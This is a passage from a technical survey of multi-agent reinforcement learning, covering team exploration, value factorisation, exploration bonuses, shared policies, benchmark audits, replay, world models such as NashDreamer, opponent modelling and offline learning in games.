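An exploiter is rewarded for finding weaknesses in another agent's strategy. A team that shares one reward has no opponent to expose its weaknesses, and it can miss a much better plan because no member can discover it alone.

Suppose four agents have five actions each and choose at random 10% of the time. Each agent then tries any particular unusual action with probability 0.1 × 1/5 = 0.02, or once in 50 steps on average. If a new plan needs all four to make the right unusual move at the same step, the probability is 0.02⁴, or about one in six million. If they must do this two steps in a row, the probability falls to about one in 39 trillion.

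### The climbing game

Even when agents try the right actions, the results can mislead them. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) studies this with the climbing game, in which two agents choose actions at the same time and both receive the reward in the table. The last column and row give each action's average reward when the partner chooses at random.

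| | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 | Agent 2: action 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: action 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Agent 1: action 2 | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| Agent 1: action 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |
| Average | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 | |

The highest possible reward is 11, but early in training both agents choose almost at random, so action 3 looks best to each. When both play it, the reward is 5. Agent 2 can then raise the reward to 6 by switching to action 2, and agent 1 can raise it to 7 by doing the same. The agents then stay at this Nash equilibrium, where the reward is 4 less than the best pair of actions would give.

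Further exploration does not help much. If each agent still chooses at random in 10% of rounds, agent 1 tries action 1 about 30 times in 900 rounds. In 28 of those rounds, agent 2 plays action 2 and the team loses 30. Both agents choose action 1 only once. Agent 1's average payoff for action 1, its half of the best plan, is therefore about −27.6. For action 1 to look better than action 3, agent 2 would have to choose action 1 about 65% of the time and split the rest equally between its other two actions.

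Agents come to prefer actions that do tolerably well with many of their partners' actions over those that do best with the right partner action. This problem is known as relative overgeneralisation.

In a second game, Claus and Boutilier varied the penalty for a mismatch. Two of the nine action pairs give a reward of 10, a safe pair gives 2, and mixing actions from the two best pairs brings the penalty. When the penalty is 100, an action from one of the best pairs averages −30 with a partner who acts at random, while the safe action averages 0.67. The agents reached one of the best pairs less often as the penalty grew.

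Seeing the partner's actions made surprisingly little difference. Some agents learned a separate value for every pair of actions, so they could learn that a certain pair gave a reward of 10. But they still chose actions by averaging these values over the partner's past actions, which made the good actions look bad.

One remedy is optimism, where an agent ignores most low rewards early in training and takes more of them into account later, or judges each action by the best reward it has ever brought. Under the second rule, action 1 in the climbing game would be worth 11. But if rewards are random, this rule overvalues actions that occasionally bring a high reward. An action that gives a reward of 20 one time in ten and otherwise nothing would look better than one that always gives 11.

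### Dividing the team's value among its members

Value factorisation is a common way to train a team whose members must later act separately. During training, the method learns a value Qᵢ for each agent's own actions and combines them into an estimate for the whole team:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}=f(Q_1,\dots,Q_n)$$

Value-decomposition networks (VDN) estimate the team's value by adding the agents' individual values. QMIX, a later method, combines them with a network constrained so that the team's value never falls when an agent's own value rises. With either method, the agents can find the joint action with the highest estimated value by each picking its own highest-valued action, without searching through all the combinations.

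The restriction that makes this convenient also limits what the estimate can represent. If all nine action pairs in the climbing game are equally common in the data, the best-fitting sum gives −9.2 for the pair with a reward of 11 and 8.8 for the pair with a reward of 5. QMIX can't represent the game exactly either, because agent 1's ranking of its actions depends on what agent 2 does. Action 1 is better than action 3 if agent 2 plays action 1, but much worse if agent 2 plays action 2.

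A better estimate may not be enough if the agents cannot coordinate their actions. In *Action-Graph Policies*, Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) tested six agents who each see a private number between 0 and 1. The team succeeds if exactly the two agents with the highest numbers act. If each agent acts whenever its number is above 2/3, exactly two act in only 32.9% of rounds. Existing methods succeeded 23% to 45% of the time, with QMIX lowest.

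Gupta and colleagues' method succeeded 95.7% of the time, but its agents exchange information based on everyone's observations before they choose their actions. When the researchers removed the links between agents, performance fell to about the level of independent agents. The improvement therefore comes from communication, and a team that cannot communicate during play would not get it. Such a team struggles because the right pair of agents to act depends on information spread across the team. If any pair would do, the same two agents could act every time.

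### When an action is also a message

Teammates who cannot talk may still communicate through what they do. In the card game Hanabi, players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's cards except their own. The team must play cards of each colour in ascending order, and can give only a limited number of hints about colours and numbers. Good players look beyond a hint's literal content, because a hint about a card may also mean that the card is safe to play now.

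Random exploration makes such messages unreliable. Suppose a player would give a hint meaning "play your newest card" on 5% of turns, but picks one of ten actions at random on 20% of turns. It then gives the hint deliberately on 4% of turns and by accident on 2%, so a third of these hints are accidental. If the team gains one point when the partner follows a deliberate hint and loses three when the partner follows an accidental one, following every hint loses an average of a third of a point per hint. The partner learns to ignore the hint, and the first player then has no reason to give it.

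If players acted randomly on only 2% of turns, about 96% of these hints would be deliberate, but the players would hardly ever try a new signal. Hu and Foerster (2019) used centralised training to get around this conflict in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

1. On each turn, the player works out its greedy action, the one with the highest estimated value.
2. With a small probability, the training program replaces it with a random action.
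3. The game continues from the action actually taken, but the teammates' networks receive both that action and the greedy one.
4. After training, players always take the greedy action. The two inputs are then identical, and teammates need nothing beyond what they can see.

In the example, the partner could tell deliberate hints from accidental ones throughout training, so the convention would survive, although the accidental hints would still waste turns. Hu and Foerster's agents achieved the best self-play results of any learning method at the time, with teams of two to five players.

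Self-play results do not show that an agent can cooperate with strangers. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) note in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* that agents trained together typically develop efficient but arbitrary conventions that break down with unfamiliar partners. One team may use a hint to mean "play" while another uses the same hint to mean "keep".

### Committing, influencing and counting

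Between 2019 and 2021, researchers developed three ways to make a team's exploration less haphazard. The first, MAVEN, makes the team commit to one way of playing for a whole episode. It draws a random label z at the start and gives it to every agent, whose action values then depend on the label. To make the labels lead to different behaviour, it adds a reward of

$$\log q(z\mid\tau)$$

where q is a second network's estimate of the label after watching the episode τ. With 16 equally likely labels, this term is 0 if the network always recognises the label and −2.8 if it can only guess. Once one label stands for the four-agent plan above, the team carries out the whole plan in one episode out of 16, whereas independent random moves would almost never produce it. The labels do not guarantee that any of the 16 behaviours is the useful one.

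A second approach rewards agents for influencing each other. In the version that Tonghan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, the reward for agent 1 is

$$\log\frac{p(s_2'\mid s_1,a_1,s_2,a_2)}{p(s_2'\mid s_2,a_2)}$$

where s and a are the agents' states and actions, and s₂′ is agent 2's next state. Suppose agent 2 tries to walk through a door that opens only while agent 1 stands on a switch. If agent 1 has been on the switch in 10% of these attempts, agent 2 normally gets through 10% of the time. When agent 1 does stand on the switch, success is certain, and agent 1 earns log(1/0.1) = 2.3. This happens before the team has found whatever is behind the door. But blocking a teammate's path also counts as influence, so a second version weights influence by its effect on the teammate's future rewards.

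The third approach counts visits, but only over chosen parts of the joint state. Four robots on a 10 × 10 grid have 100 million possible joint positions, far too many to count usefully, whereas any two of them have only 10,000. Cooperative multi-agent exploration (CMAE) compares such restricted spaces by their normalised entropy:

$$\frac{-\sum_s p(s)\log p(s)}{\log |S|}$$

Here p(s) is the share of visits that went to s, and |S| is the number of possibilities. The measure is 1 if the visits are evenly spread and close to 0 if nearly all went to the same place. CMAE looks for a space with uneven visits, picks a rarely visited point in it as a common goal, and rewards the agents for reaching that goal together. It works best when only a few parts of the state matter, as with two robots and two switches. Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for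 Multiagent Exploration*, point out that methods of this kind depend on explicit goals or simplifications and do not measure how much each agent contributes to the joint exploration.

### Rewarding each agent's contribution

The simplest novelty reward depends only on an agent's own observations. Aydeniz and colleagues use log(d + 1) as their baseline, where d is the distance from an agent's new observation to one of its nearest earlier observations in the episode. If three rovers drive into the same unexplored crater, each earns the full reward, even though one rover would have been enough.

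Their own reward compares what an agent sees now with what would have happened if its observation had stayed the same:

$$r_i=\log p(o_t^i\mid o_t^{-i})-\log p(o_{t-1}^i\mid o_t^{-i})$$

The first term is the likelihood of agent i's current observation, given what its teammates now see. The second is the likelihood of its previous observation under the same conditions. The method estimates both by counting.

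1. A fixed random network compresses each agent's observation to four numbers, and the method joins these into one description of what the team sees. For ten rovers, it has 40 numbers.
2. The method makes a second description in which agent i's observation is the one from the previous step.
3. It measures how far each description is from its k-th nearest neighbour among earlier team descriptions, and takes the larger distance as a radius.
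4. It counts how many of agent i's own earlier observations lie within that radius of its current observation and of its previous one.

The estimated reward is ψ(n + 1) − ψ(n′ + 1), where n and n′ are the numbers of earlier observations near the current observation and the previous one, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm. If n is 3 and n′ is 9, the difference is about −1.0. Before training on this number, the method reverses its sign and applies log(1 + eˣ) to make it positive, which gives 1.3. Swapping the counts would give 0.3.

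The agent therefore earns more for moving somewhere less familiar. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation that agents should earn more when their observations fit the team's joint behaviour. That explanation fits the formula before its sign is changed. Teammates affect the final reward only through the radius.

The main tests use simulated rovers that must observe points of interest. A point counts only if enough rovers are near it at once, and the team receives its reward at the end of the episode. The hardest version has a single distant point that the whole team of three to six rovers must reach together. Rovers with only the individual novelty reward failed, and maps of their movements show them crowding into the same areas. Rovers with the counterfactual reward learned to solve the task.

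Combining the two rewards sped up learning when there were two points and more rovers than any one point needed. A weight of 0.5 on individual novelty worked best there, but 0.1 was better in settings where individual novelty alone failed. The counterfactual reward also beat individual novelty in three games with three cooperating agents and one adversary.

These comparisons leave out MAVEN, influence rewards and CMAE, so they show an advantage only over individual novelty. The rovers also had help from the program, which multiplied a rover's exploration bonus by a point of interest's value when the rover came within range. This indicated where to stay before the team had earned any reward. Aydeniz and colleagues expect the estimates to become less accurate in larger teams, where the joint description has more dimensions.

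### Exploring without giving up what works

Adding a novelty reward to the team's reward can also undo cooperation that the agents have already learned. If four robots are balancing a load on a rod, one may earn a bonus by wandering off, causing the load to fall. Researchers usually multiply the bonus by a small weight β to limit this problem, but the right weight varies by task.

Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, replace the weight with a constraint. Their method, EFXplorer, looks for the policies that collect the most novelty without earning less of the team's reward than the current policies do. An epigraph form rewrites a constrained problem like this one with an extra variable, which here is an exploration budget zᵢ for each agent. At each step, the method calculates

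$$\min\{A^{\text{ext}},\,S_i^{\text{int}}\}$$

where A is the advantage of the team's joint action for the real task, and S is the novelty reward that agent i can still expect minus what remains of its budget. If A is smaller, the update follows the task. If S is smaller, the update follows the novelty reward instead.

Suppose an action has a task advantage of −2 and a novelty surplus of 3. The update uses the smaller value, −2, so it makes the action less likely, however large the bonus. Adding the two values with equal weights would give 1 and make the action more likely.

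After each round of training, the method selects the episodes that earned more than a running average of good results. It then moves the budgets towards the amounts of novelty collected in the most novel of these episodes, so exploration grows only when it has accompanied good performance.

The novelty reward measures how long it takes to get somewhere. The distance from state x to state y is

$$d(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid y)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

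where p(y|x) is the share of its future time that an agent starting at x will spend at y, with later steps counting for less. If an agent that starts at y will spend half its time there, and one that starts at x only 5%, the distance is log 10 = 2.3. The reward for each new state is its distance from the closest earlier state in the episode. Two points on either side of a wall can therefore be far apart even if they are next to each other on the map.

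Son and colleagues tested the method on robot tasks and on SMAX, a fast imitation of the StarCraft challenge. In one SMAX task, five marines fight six. The table gives the team's average reward on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a fixed reference score.

| Training steps | EFXplorer | Weighted bonus, β = 0.1 | Weighted bonus, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 10 million | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
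| 15 million | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 20 million | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

By the end, EFXplorer's team won 60% of its battles. It had learned to stay together, draw a few enemies forward and attack them while it outnumbered them. During 80% of its fighting time, at least as many marines were attacking as there were enemies in range. With the weighted bonuses, this figure was 30% or less, and the marines died early.

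EFXplorer's advantage is much smaller where a weighted bonus already works. In a game of tag, EFXplorer took 11.25 million steps to reach a score of 0.8 and the weighted bonus took 11.70 million, averaged over five settings of each method. Their final scores were almost equal. EFXplorer also takes about 1.7 times as long to train as MAPPO without a bonus.

The method's guarantee is weaker than its aim. If every action has a non-negative task advantage under the current policies, the new policies cannot do worse, but the practical update only approximates this condition. Son and colleagues also bound the error from judging new policies by the situations the old ones reached, but this bound grows with the number of agents. If later rewards count for 1% less per step and each of five agents shifts its action probabilities by at most 0.01, the error could be about 20 times the largest one-step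 advantage.

The two 2026 methods differ on whose novelty to reward. Aydeniz and colleagues found that rewarding individual novelty makes agents duplicate each other's work, but Son and colleagues got better results from individual novelty than from novelty over the joint state. Their tasks may explain the difference. Most of Son and colleagues' tasks reward partial progress, such as moving a package closer to its goal, so the team's reward can guide individual exploration. In the single-point rover task, the team gets no reward until all the rovers arrive. EFXplorer would probably stall there, because if every episode scores zero, none beats the average and the budgets never grow.

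### One network for the whole team

Parameter sharing saves samples in another way, by having all the agents use the same network, so that what one learns is immediately available to the rest. If 900 agents act at once, each step of the environment gives that network 900 examples, whereas separate networks would get one each. The agents can also share a store of past experience.

Agents with the same network and the same observation have the same policy, which is a problem if they need different roles. Son and colleagues turned off parameter sharing for one task, in which two robots must swap ends of a corridor that is too narrow for both, so one has to give way.

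Sharing a policy can also interact badly with exploration. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid, where each repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours, choosing to cooperate or defect. In a typical setting, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 1.25 and the cooperator loses 0.25. An agent sees only its own last action and those of its neighbours, so there are 32 possible observations.

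Weng and Lee trained the agents for 95,000 steps with decreasing randomness, then measured how often they cooperated over 5,000 steps without learning, averaging each result over 30 runs. With little exploration, cooperation stayed fairly high. The more the agents explored during training, the less they cooperated afterwards, and the closer together the network's estimated values for cooperating and defecting became. The values did not diverge or oscillate, so the agents had settled on a poor outcome. Grids with 1,600 and 2,500 agents gave similar results.

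Weng and Lee's explanation is that the same observation means different things at different stages of training. Four cooperating neighbours may be reliable partners at one stage and may be cooperating only through random play at another, but the network has to assign both cases the same value. They tested this by changing which agents share a network and what the network receives as input.

| Change | Effect as exploration increases |
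|---|---|
| None | Cooperation falls steadily |
| Ten networks, each shared by 90 agents | Cooperation starts much lower, but resistance to harsher payoffs partly recovers at high exploration |
| Current level of randomness added to the input | Modest gain at first, then worse than no change |
| Training progress added to the input | Large gain in a narrow middle range, then a sharp fall |
| Both signals added | Cooperation stays stable and rises slightly |

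The result with both signals supports the explanation, but the evidence for splitting the network is weaker. Weng and Lee measured the harshest payoffs at which agents still cooperated. They counted 55% cooperation as success for the single network but only 15% for the ten networks, because the ten networks cooperated so little. Splitting the network changed the trend but did not make the population more cooperative.

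The layout of the neighbourhoods mattered less than the paper's abstract suggests. Cooperation declined in almost the same way on a grid and on a random network in which each agent had four neighbours. Cooperation stayed low throughout only on a small-world network, where some links connect distant agents.

The conflict of interest between agents limits what this experiment can show about teams. In a single round, defecting earns an agent 0.25 more whatever its neighbour does, so cooperating is worthwhile only if neighbours respond to it later. Random actions make those responses less dependable, which gives even a perfect learner a reason to defect. If each pair shared its total reward, two cooperators would earn 2, a mixed pair 1 and two defectors 0. Cooperating would then always add 1, and the dilemma would disappear. Mixing experience from different stages of training could still harm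 a team with a common reward, but this experiment does not show how much.

### What the team benchmarks test

Many of these methods earned their reputation on benchmark tasks that may not require agents to deal with partial views. The best known is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), whose units see only what is near them. Tessera and colleagues cite Ellis and others, who found that many SMAC maps have open-loop solutions, meaning that a team can succeed with a fixed sequence of actions that ignores what its units observe. Ellis and others therefore designed SMACv2, which varies the unit types and starting positions so that a memorised sequence no longer works. They did not measure how much hidden information SMACv2 requires agents to handle.

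Tessera and colleagues tried to measure how much hidden information matters in 37 scenarios, including maps from both versions of SMAC as well as Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked. They trained agents with and without memory using the same algorithms, since agents that remember past observations should do better if hidden information matters. The agents with memory reliably did better in only 43% of the scenarios. Their actions depended on their history in every scenario, but often this brought no extra reward.

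They also measured how much an agent's past helps predict a teammate's next action after accounting for the teammate's own past. In a task where a speaker sees the goal and must guide a listener using a narrow message channel, this dependence was strong, and memory raised the score by 14.8 points. In a related task where agents receive the goal information again at every step, memory added 6.5 points. Both tasks belong to the small particle worlds, the only group in which every scenario passed all of the audit's tests for memory and coordination.

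The audit examines what current algorithms learn, not what the best possible team would do. If a scenario has an excellent strategy that requires memory, but neither kind of agent explores well enough to find it, the two will score the same. Memory will then look unnecessary, and the task can seem easier than it is.

A benchmark can also fail to require teamwork. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that agents tend to take a non-cooperative option whenever one is available. Existing task generators rarely rule out such options. One makes Overcooked kitchens at three levels of difficulty but doesn't check at any level whether a single agent could cook and deliver the meal alone. The paper proposes a generator whose solver certifies how much cooperation each layout needs, so researchers can train and test agents on different layouts that require the same amount of cooperation.

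A task tests joint exploration only if it also withholds reward until several agents have acted correctly together. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) includes tasks of this kind, along with some in which agents observe images. The single-point rover task is also of this kind. EFXplorer had its clearest success in the battle of five marines against six, which comes from the original SMAC and is a weaker test of whether a team can explore with partial views.

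## Can recorded games or a learned model replace fresh play?

Many of the methods described so far use each episode for a few updates and then discard it. Agents would need fewer new episodes if they could learn more from games already played, or practise in games generated by a learned model.

### Replaying old episodes

Experience replay stores past episodes and trains on them repeatedly. This suits a single agent in a fixed environment, where an action that worked before still works. In a game, the stored results are still accurate, but how often each one appears reflects policies the players no longer use.

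Suppose player 2 in Kuhn poker used to bluff with every Jack but now bluffs with only one Jack in ten. In the stored hands where player 1 passed with the Queen and player 2 bet, player 2 held a Jack half the time, so calling seems to break even, while folding loses 1. Against the current policy, only one bet in eleven is a bluff, so calling loses 1.64 on average.

Importance weights correct this. Bets with a Jack are now a tenth as likely, so they get a weight of 0.1, while bets with a King keep a weight of 1. The weighted average for calling is then the correct −1.64. In self-play, the training program has access to all the policies, so it can calculate these weights.

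Each episode's weight is a product of one factor per decision, so the weights become very uneven as episodes get longer. Suppose the old policies chose each of two actions half the time at every decision, and the new ones choose one of them 75% of the time. Each decision then contributes a factor of 1.5 or 0.5. A common measure of how much information remains is the number of episodes divided by the average squared weight. By this measure, 1,000 stored episodes are equivalent to about 107 new ones if each contains ten decisions, 12 if each contains 20, and less than one if each contains 40.

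Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, compared Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD) with and without replay. They capped the weights at 100 because training in Battleship diverged without a cap. Replay helped in Leduc poker and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. In 13-card Goofspiel, where the program replayed 26 old games for every new one, the estimated NashConv was worse with replay (0.499) than without it (0.356). They attribute this to the variance of the weights.

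Single-agent methods also often train on fragments from the middle of stored episodes. With hidden information, the mix of situations within an infoset would then depend on how old opponents played, much as it does when training resets to recorded states. Holeček and Lisý therefore always replay whole games from the start.

### Telling the rules from the opponent's habits

A world model is a network that learns to predict what happens next, so that agents can practise in simulated games. A game's rules don't change when the players' policies do, so a model of the rules stays valid throughout training. But a learner that can't see the opponent's actions may mistake the opponent's policy for part of the rules.

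Holeček and Lisý show this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which wins and losses involving paper count double. Suppose the opponent plays rock 80% of the time and paper and scissors 10% each. A learner that records only its own actions and rewards finds that paper earns 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.4 on average. If the opponent switches to 80% scissors and 10% each of rock and paper, paper loses 1.4 on average, even though the rules are the same. A learner that records both players' actions needs to see each of the nine combinations only once, and those results stay correct whatever the opponent does.

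More data would not help the first learner, because an opponent who always plays rock produces the same records as a game in which paper always wins two units. The rules are then unidentifiable, meaning that the data cannot determine them.

In a test over ten training runs, a model given both players' actions learned the rewards perfectly. A model given only one player's actions learned when the game ended and which actions were legal, but its average reward error was about 1.0. The second model could not have done much better, because every action earns zero on average at equilibrium, and always predicting zero would give an average error of 0.96.

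### NashDreamer

Holeček and Lisý's method, NashDreamer, trains a single world model on both players' actions and observations. It builds on DreamerV3, a world-model method for single agents, and repeats four steps.

1. The players complete 64 real games, using policies that include some exploration.
2. The program updates the world model. A recurrent network summarises the game so far, and a random code represents the outcome of chance events. From these, the model predicts the reward, the legal actions, whether the game has ended and what each player observes.
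3. The model generates complete imagined games. Each player has a separate memory, built only from its own actions and observations, and its policy sees only that memory.
4. R-NaD or magnetic mirror descent (MMD) updates the policies on the real and imagined games together, with a critic that sees both memories.

The third step starts only after 1,000 or 2,000 updates, when the model is no longer very inaccurate. It generates one imagined game for each position in a real game, so each real game of 13-card Goofspiel produces 13 imagined ones.

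Keeping a separate memory for each player keeps hidden information hidden in the imagined games. Training requires each memory to reproduce its own player's latest observation and action, and the two memories together to reproduce the full state. If training had only the second requirement, the memory of a player who saw everything could supply all the information, and the other player's memory might learn nothing.

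The policies would converge to a Nash equilibrium if the model matched the game exactly and stopped changing, and if R-NaD used exact payoffs. In practice, the model keeps changing and both the model and R-NaD rely on samples, so the evidence comes from experiments, each with ten training runs per method.

In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, NashDreamer needed about a quarter as many real interactions as R-NaD alone to reach R-NaD's final exploitability. For two larger games, Holeček and Lisý estimated NashConv by training ten PPO opponents against each player and keeping the best result, which gives a lower bound on the true value.

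| Method | Goofspiel, 20,000 updates | Goofspiel, 30,000 updates | Battleship, 20,000 updates | Battleship, 30,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-NaD | 0.448 | 0.356 | 1.326 | 1.155 |
| NashDreamer with R-NaD | 0.250 | 0.168 | 1.184 | 1.169 |
| MMD | 0.741 | 0.732 | 1.161 | 1.022 |
| NashDreamer with MMD | 0.791 | 0.763 | 0.969 | 0.817 |

Each update used 64 new games, so 30,000 updates took 1.92 million games. In Goofspiel, NashDreamer with R-NaD did better after 1.28 million games than R-NaD alone did after 1.92 million. Individual runs overlapped, but the final averages of 0.168 and 0.356 differ by more than three standard errors. However, the world model made MMD slightly worse in Goofspiel, and by the end of training it no longer helped R-NaD in Battleship.

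Win rates in direct matches did not track exploitability. NashDreamer with R-NaD won 49.7% of its Goofspiel games against plain R-NaD, although its estimated NashConv was less than half of plain R-NaD's. In Battleship it beat every other method tested but was the second most exploitable at the end. As with AlphaStar's ratings, a high win rate against a fixed group of opponents does not rule out weaknesses.

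NashDreamer saves real games but not computation. It used roughly ten times as many steps as R-NaD alone, counting imagined ones, to reach a similar exploitability. This trade-off is worthwhile if real interaction is slow or expensive, as in cyber defence, but much less so with a fast simulator.

### When the model ignores the deal

With its default settings, NashDreamer did worse in Leduc poker than R-NaD alone. Each player in Leduc is dealt one of six cards, so there are 30 possible deals. The model could not distinguish many of them, and it often gave several cards a score of 0.3 or more instead of showing one definite card.

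The cause is a term in the model's training loss that keeps its codes predictable. After a chance event, an encoder receives the result and assigns it a code, while a separate predictor estimates the code's probabilities without access to the result. The term measures the divergence between the two. If K results are equally likely, even a perfect predictor can give each one only a probability of 1/K, so for an accurate model the term is log K every time. DreamerV3 gives this divergence a total weight of 1.1, which makes the loss 1.1 × log 30 = 3.7 for the Leduc deal.

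A model that gives every result the same code avoids this loss, but its other predictions get worse. Holeček and Lisý prove that its total loss can still be lower. In their example, a chance event has 101 equally likely results, which change one observation and the final reward by amounts between 0 and 1. An accurate model has a loss of 1.1 × log 101, or about 5.1, while a model that ignores the result and always predicts 0.5 has a loss of at most 0.94. Training therefore favours the wrong model, however many games it uses, a failure called posterior collapse.

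At the Leduc deal, an accurate model's divergence would be log 30, or 3.4. With default settings, the divergence was about 1.5, enough to distinguish only four or five equally likely deals. Reducing the weight from 1.1 to 0.11 raised the divergence to about 2.9 and brought exploitability close to that of R-NaD with replay. But the model still sometimes dealt the same card to both players, because it draws the two parts of its code independently.

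Holeček and Lisý also tried removing the part of the loss that keeps the encoder predictable. The model then distinguished every deal, but the predictor could not learn the codes as fast as they changed. At chance events, it assigned about 63% of its probability to impossible outcomes, and later in training this version was the most exploitable of the four they tested. They leave the problem open.

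Randomness causes less trouble in many video games than in card games, because slightly blurring an image rarely changes the best action, while blurring a card often does. The Goofspiel results show that NashDreamer can handle some important chance events, since the game's point cards appeared in random order.

Other multi-agent world models serve different purposes. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) presents LAMIR, which uses its model to plan ahead during play and groups similar infosets to keep the search small. It substantially outperformed a policy-gradient method in 15-card Goofspiel, but it applies only to games without chance events, so it could not play Leduc. For teams, Holeček and Lisý describe MAMBA (2022) and DreamerCF (2024), which combine Dreamer-style models with communication between agents. Teammates have a reason to send useful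 messages, which opponents in a zero-sum game would ignore or exploit.

### Predicting the opponent

A model of one opponent's habits is a poor guide to the game's rules, but it can be very useful against that opponent. For example, Hoehn and colleagues' learner needed only about 200 hands of Kuhn poker to come close to the best response to one opponent.

The same model hurts player 1 when it is wrong. The best response to a player 2 who never bluffs wins 1/18 per hand, 1/9 more than equilibrium play. But player 1 then folds every Queen to a bet, so if player 2 starts bluffing with every Jack, player 1 loses 5/18 per hand, 2/9 worse than equilibrium play. If these are the only two possibilities, relying on the model beats equilibrium play on average only if the model is right more than two thirds of the time.

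Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, tested opponent models in a foraging game where two agents compete for food on an 11 × 11 grid. The agents see only two or five cells around them, and never through walls. One map has five pieces of food close together. The other has seven pieces spread out behind walls, and an equal share there is 3.5 pieces.

Petran and Edelkamp's opponent model reads up to 50 past observations and produces a map of where the opponent is probably heading. After each episode, the program labels every earlier step with the food the opponent went on to reach, and these labels serve as the model's training targets. The predicted map is an extra input to a network that estimates the value of each move. They compared this agent with one that had the same network but no predicted map. Both trained for 30,000 episodes against a scripted opponent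 that went for the nearest food.

The table shows how much more food the agent with the opponent model collected on the spread-out map. "Map off" means Petran and Edelkamp replaced the predictions with zeros after training. The two training methods differ in how many real rewards they use before relying on the network's own estimate.

| Opponent | View | Three-step training | Same, map off | One-step training | Same, map off |
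|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest food (used in training) | 2 cells | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.71 | +0.28 |
| Nearest food (used in training) | 5 cells | +0.41 | −0.07 | +1.50 | +0.84 |
| Random food | 2 cells | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.66 | +0.42 |
| Random food | 5 cells | +0.52 | +0.28 | +1.16 | +0.92 |
| Follows the learner | 2 cells | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.52 | +0.52 |
| Follows the learner | 5 cells | +0.02 | −0.10 | +1.13 | +0.87 |

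With three-step training, most of the benefit came from the predictions, and switching them off usually left the agent worse than the ordinary agent, which never had them. Part of that drop may come from the unfamiliar input, since the agent had never trained with an empty map. With one-step training, the ordinary agent was unstable, and one of its runs, which the table omits, failed completely. The agent with the opponent model never failed and kept an advantage even without the map, so having the model during training had also helped it learn.

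Predictions helped little against the third opponent, which sees the whole grid and goes for food near the learner to keep the learner from eating it. The learner already knows its own position, so it gains little from predicting where this opponent will go. Predictions also helped little on the other map, where an agent that loses one piece of food can quickly reach another.

A much simpler aid, a map of where the agent believed the food and its opponent to be, sometimes worked nearly as well. When both agents also had this map, the average advantage against the training opponent fell from 0.96 to 0.04 with the wider view, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 with the narrower view.

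The comparison favours the opponent model in one respect, because the model had already trained on games between scripted agents, including the opponent that picks food at random. The rest of the learner had not encountered that opponent before. Each setting had only three runs, and no opponent learned or tried to mislead the agent.

### Why recordings of good play are not enough

In offline learning, the agent has a fixed set of recorded games and cannot play any more. A single agent can still learn a good policy if the recordings cover one, because it can estimate how well that policy does and avoid anything the data don't show. In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) proved that this coverage is not enough in a two-player game. Their example has two possible games that differ in a single payoff. The entries show what player 1 receives from player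 2.

| | Player 2: action 1 | Player 2: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: action 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Player 1: action 2 | 0 in game A, 1 in game B | 0.75 |

In game A, the equilibrium is for both players to choose action 1, and in game B it is for both to choose action 2. Suppose the recordings never contain player 1's action 2 against player 2's action 1, but contain the other three pairs of actions equally often. They then include the equilibrium of each game but cannot be used to tell the games apart. If both players choose at random, NashConv is 0.25 in either game. No pair of policies gets below 0.25 in both, and more recordings of the same kind would not help.

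The missing payoff determines whether a player would gain by leaving the equilibrium. It shows that player 1 would not gain by switching to action 2 in game A, and that player 2 would not gain by switching to action 1 in game B. Cui and Du therefore require unilateral coverage, which means the data must include everything that can happen when one player follows an equilibrium and the other plays any strategy. They proved that no weaker condition is enough in general.

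The data needed can still cover far less than the whole game. If two players have ten actions each and an equilibrium without randomisation, the data must cover 19 of the 100 action pairs. But if the equilibrium uses every action, as in rock-paper-scissors, the data must cover every pair. Recordings of strong players may lack the necessary deviations because strong players avoid bad moves.

Cui and Du also give an algorithm that succeeds under this condition. For each player, it assumes low payoffs for actions with little data, an approach called pessimism. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it needs about

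$$\frac{C^{\star}SABH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

recorded games, where S is the number of states, A and B are the players' numbers of actions, and H is the length of the game. C* measures coverage. It compares how often each situation would occur under these deviations with how often it occurs in the data, and takes the largest ratio.

For a 2 × 2 game with ε = 0.1, the formula gives 1,200 recordings if the three necessary pairs are equally common, since C* is then 3. If one of the pairs makes up only 1% of the data, C* is 100 and the requirement rises to 40,000.

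More recent work changes the algorithm but keeps the coverage condition. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, similar to the penalties that stop learners from circling. The penalty lets ordinary least-squares estimates learn one-step zero-sum games from few samples, without pessimism. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) studies the same kind of penalty in multi-step games.

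### Recordings of games with hidden information

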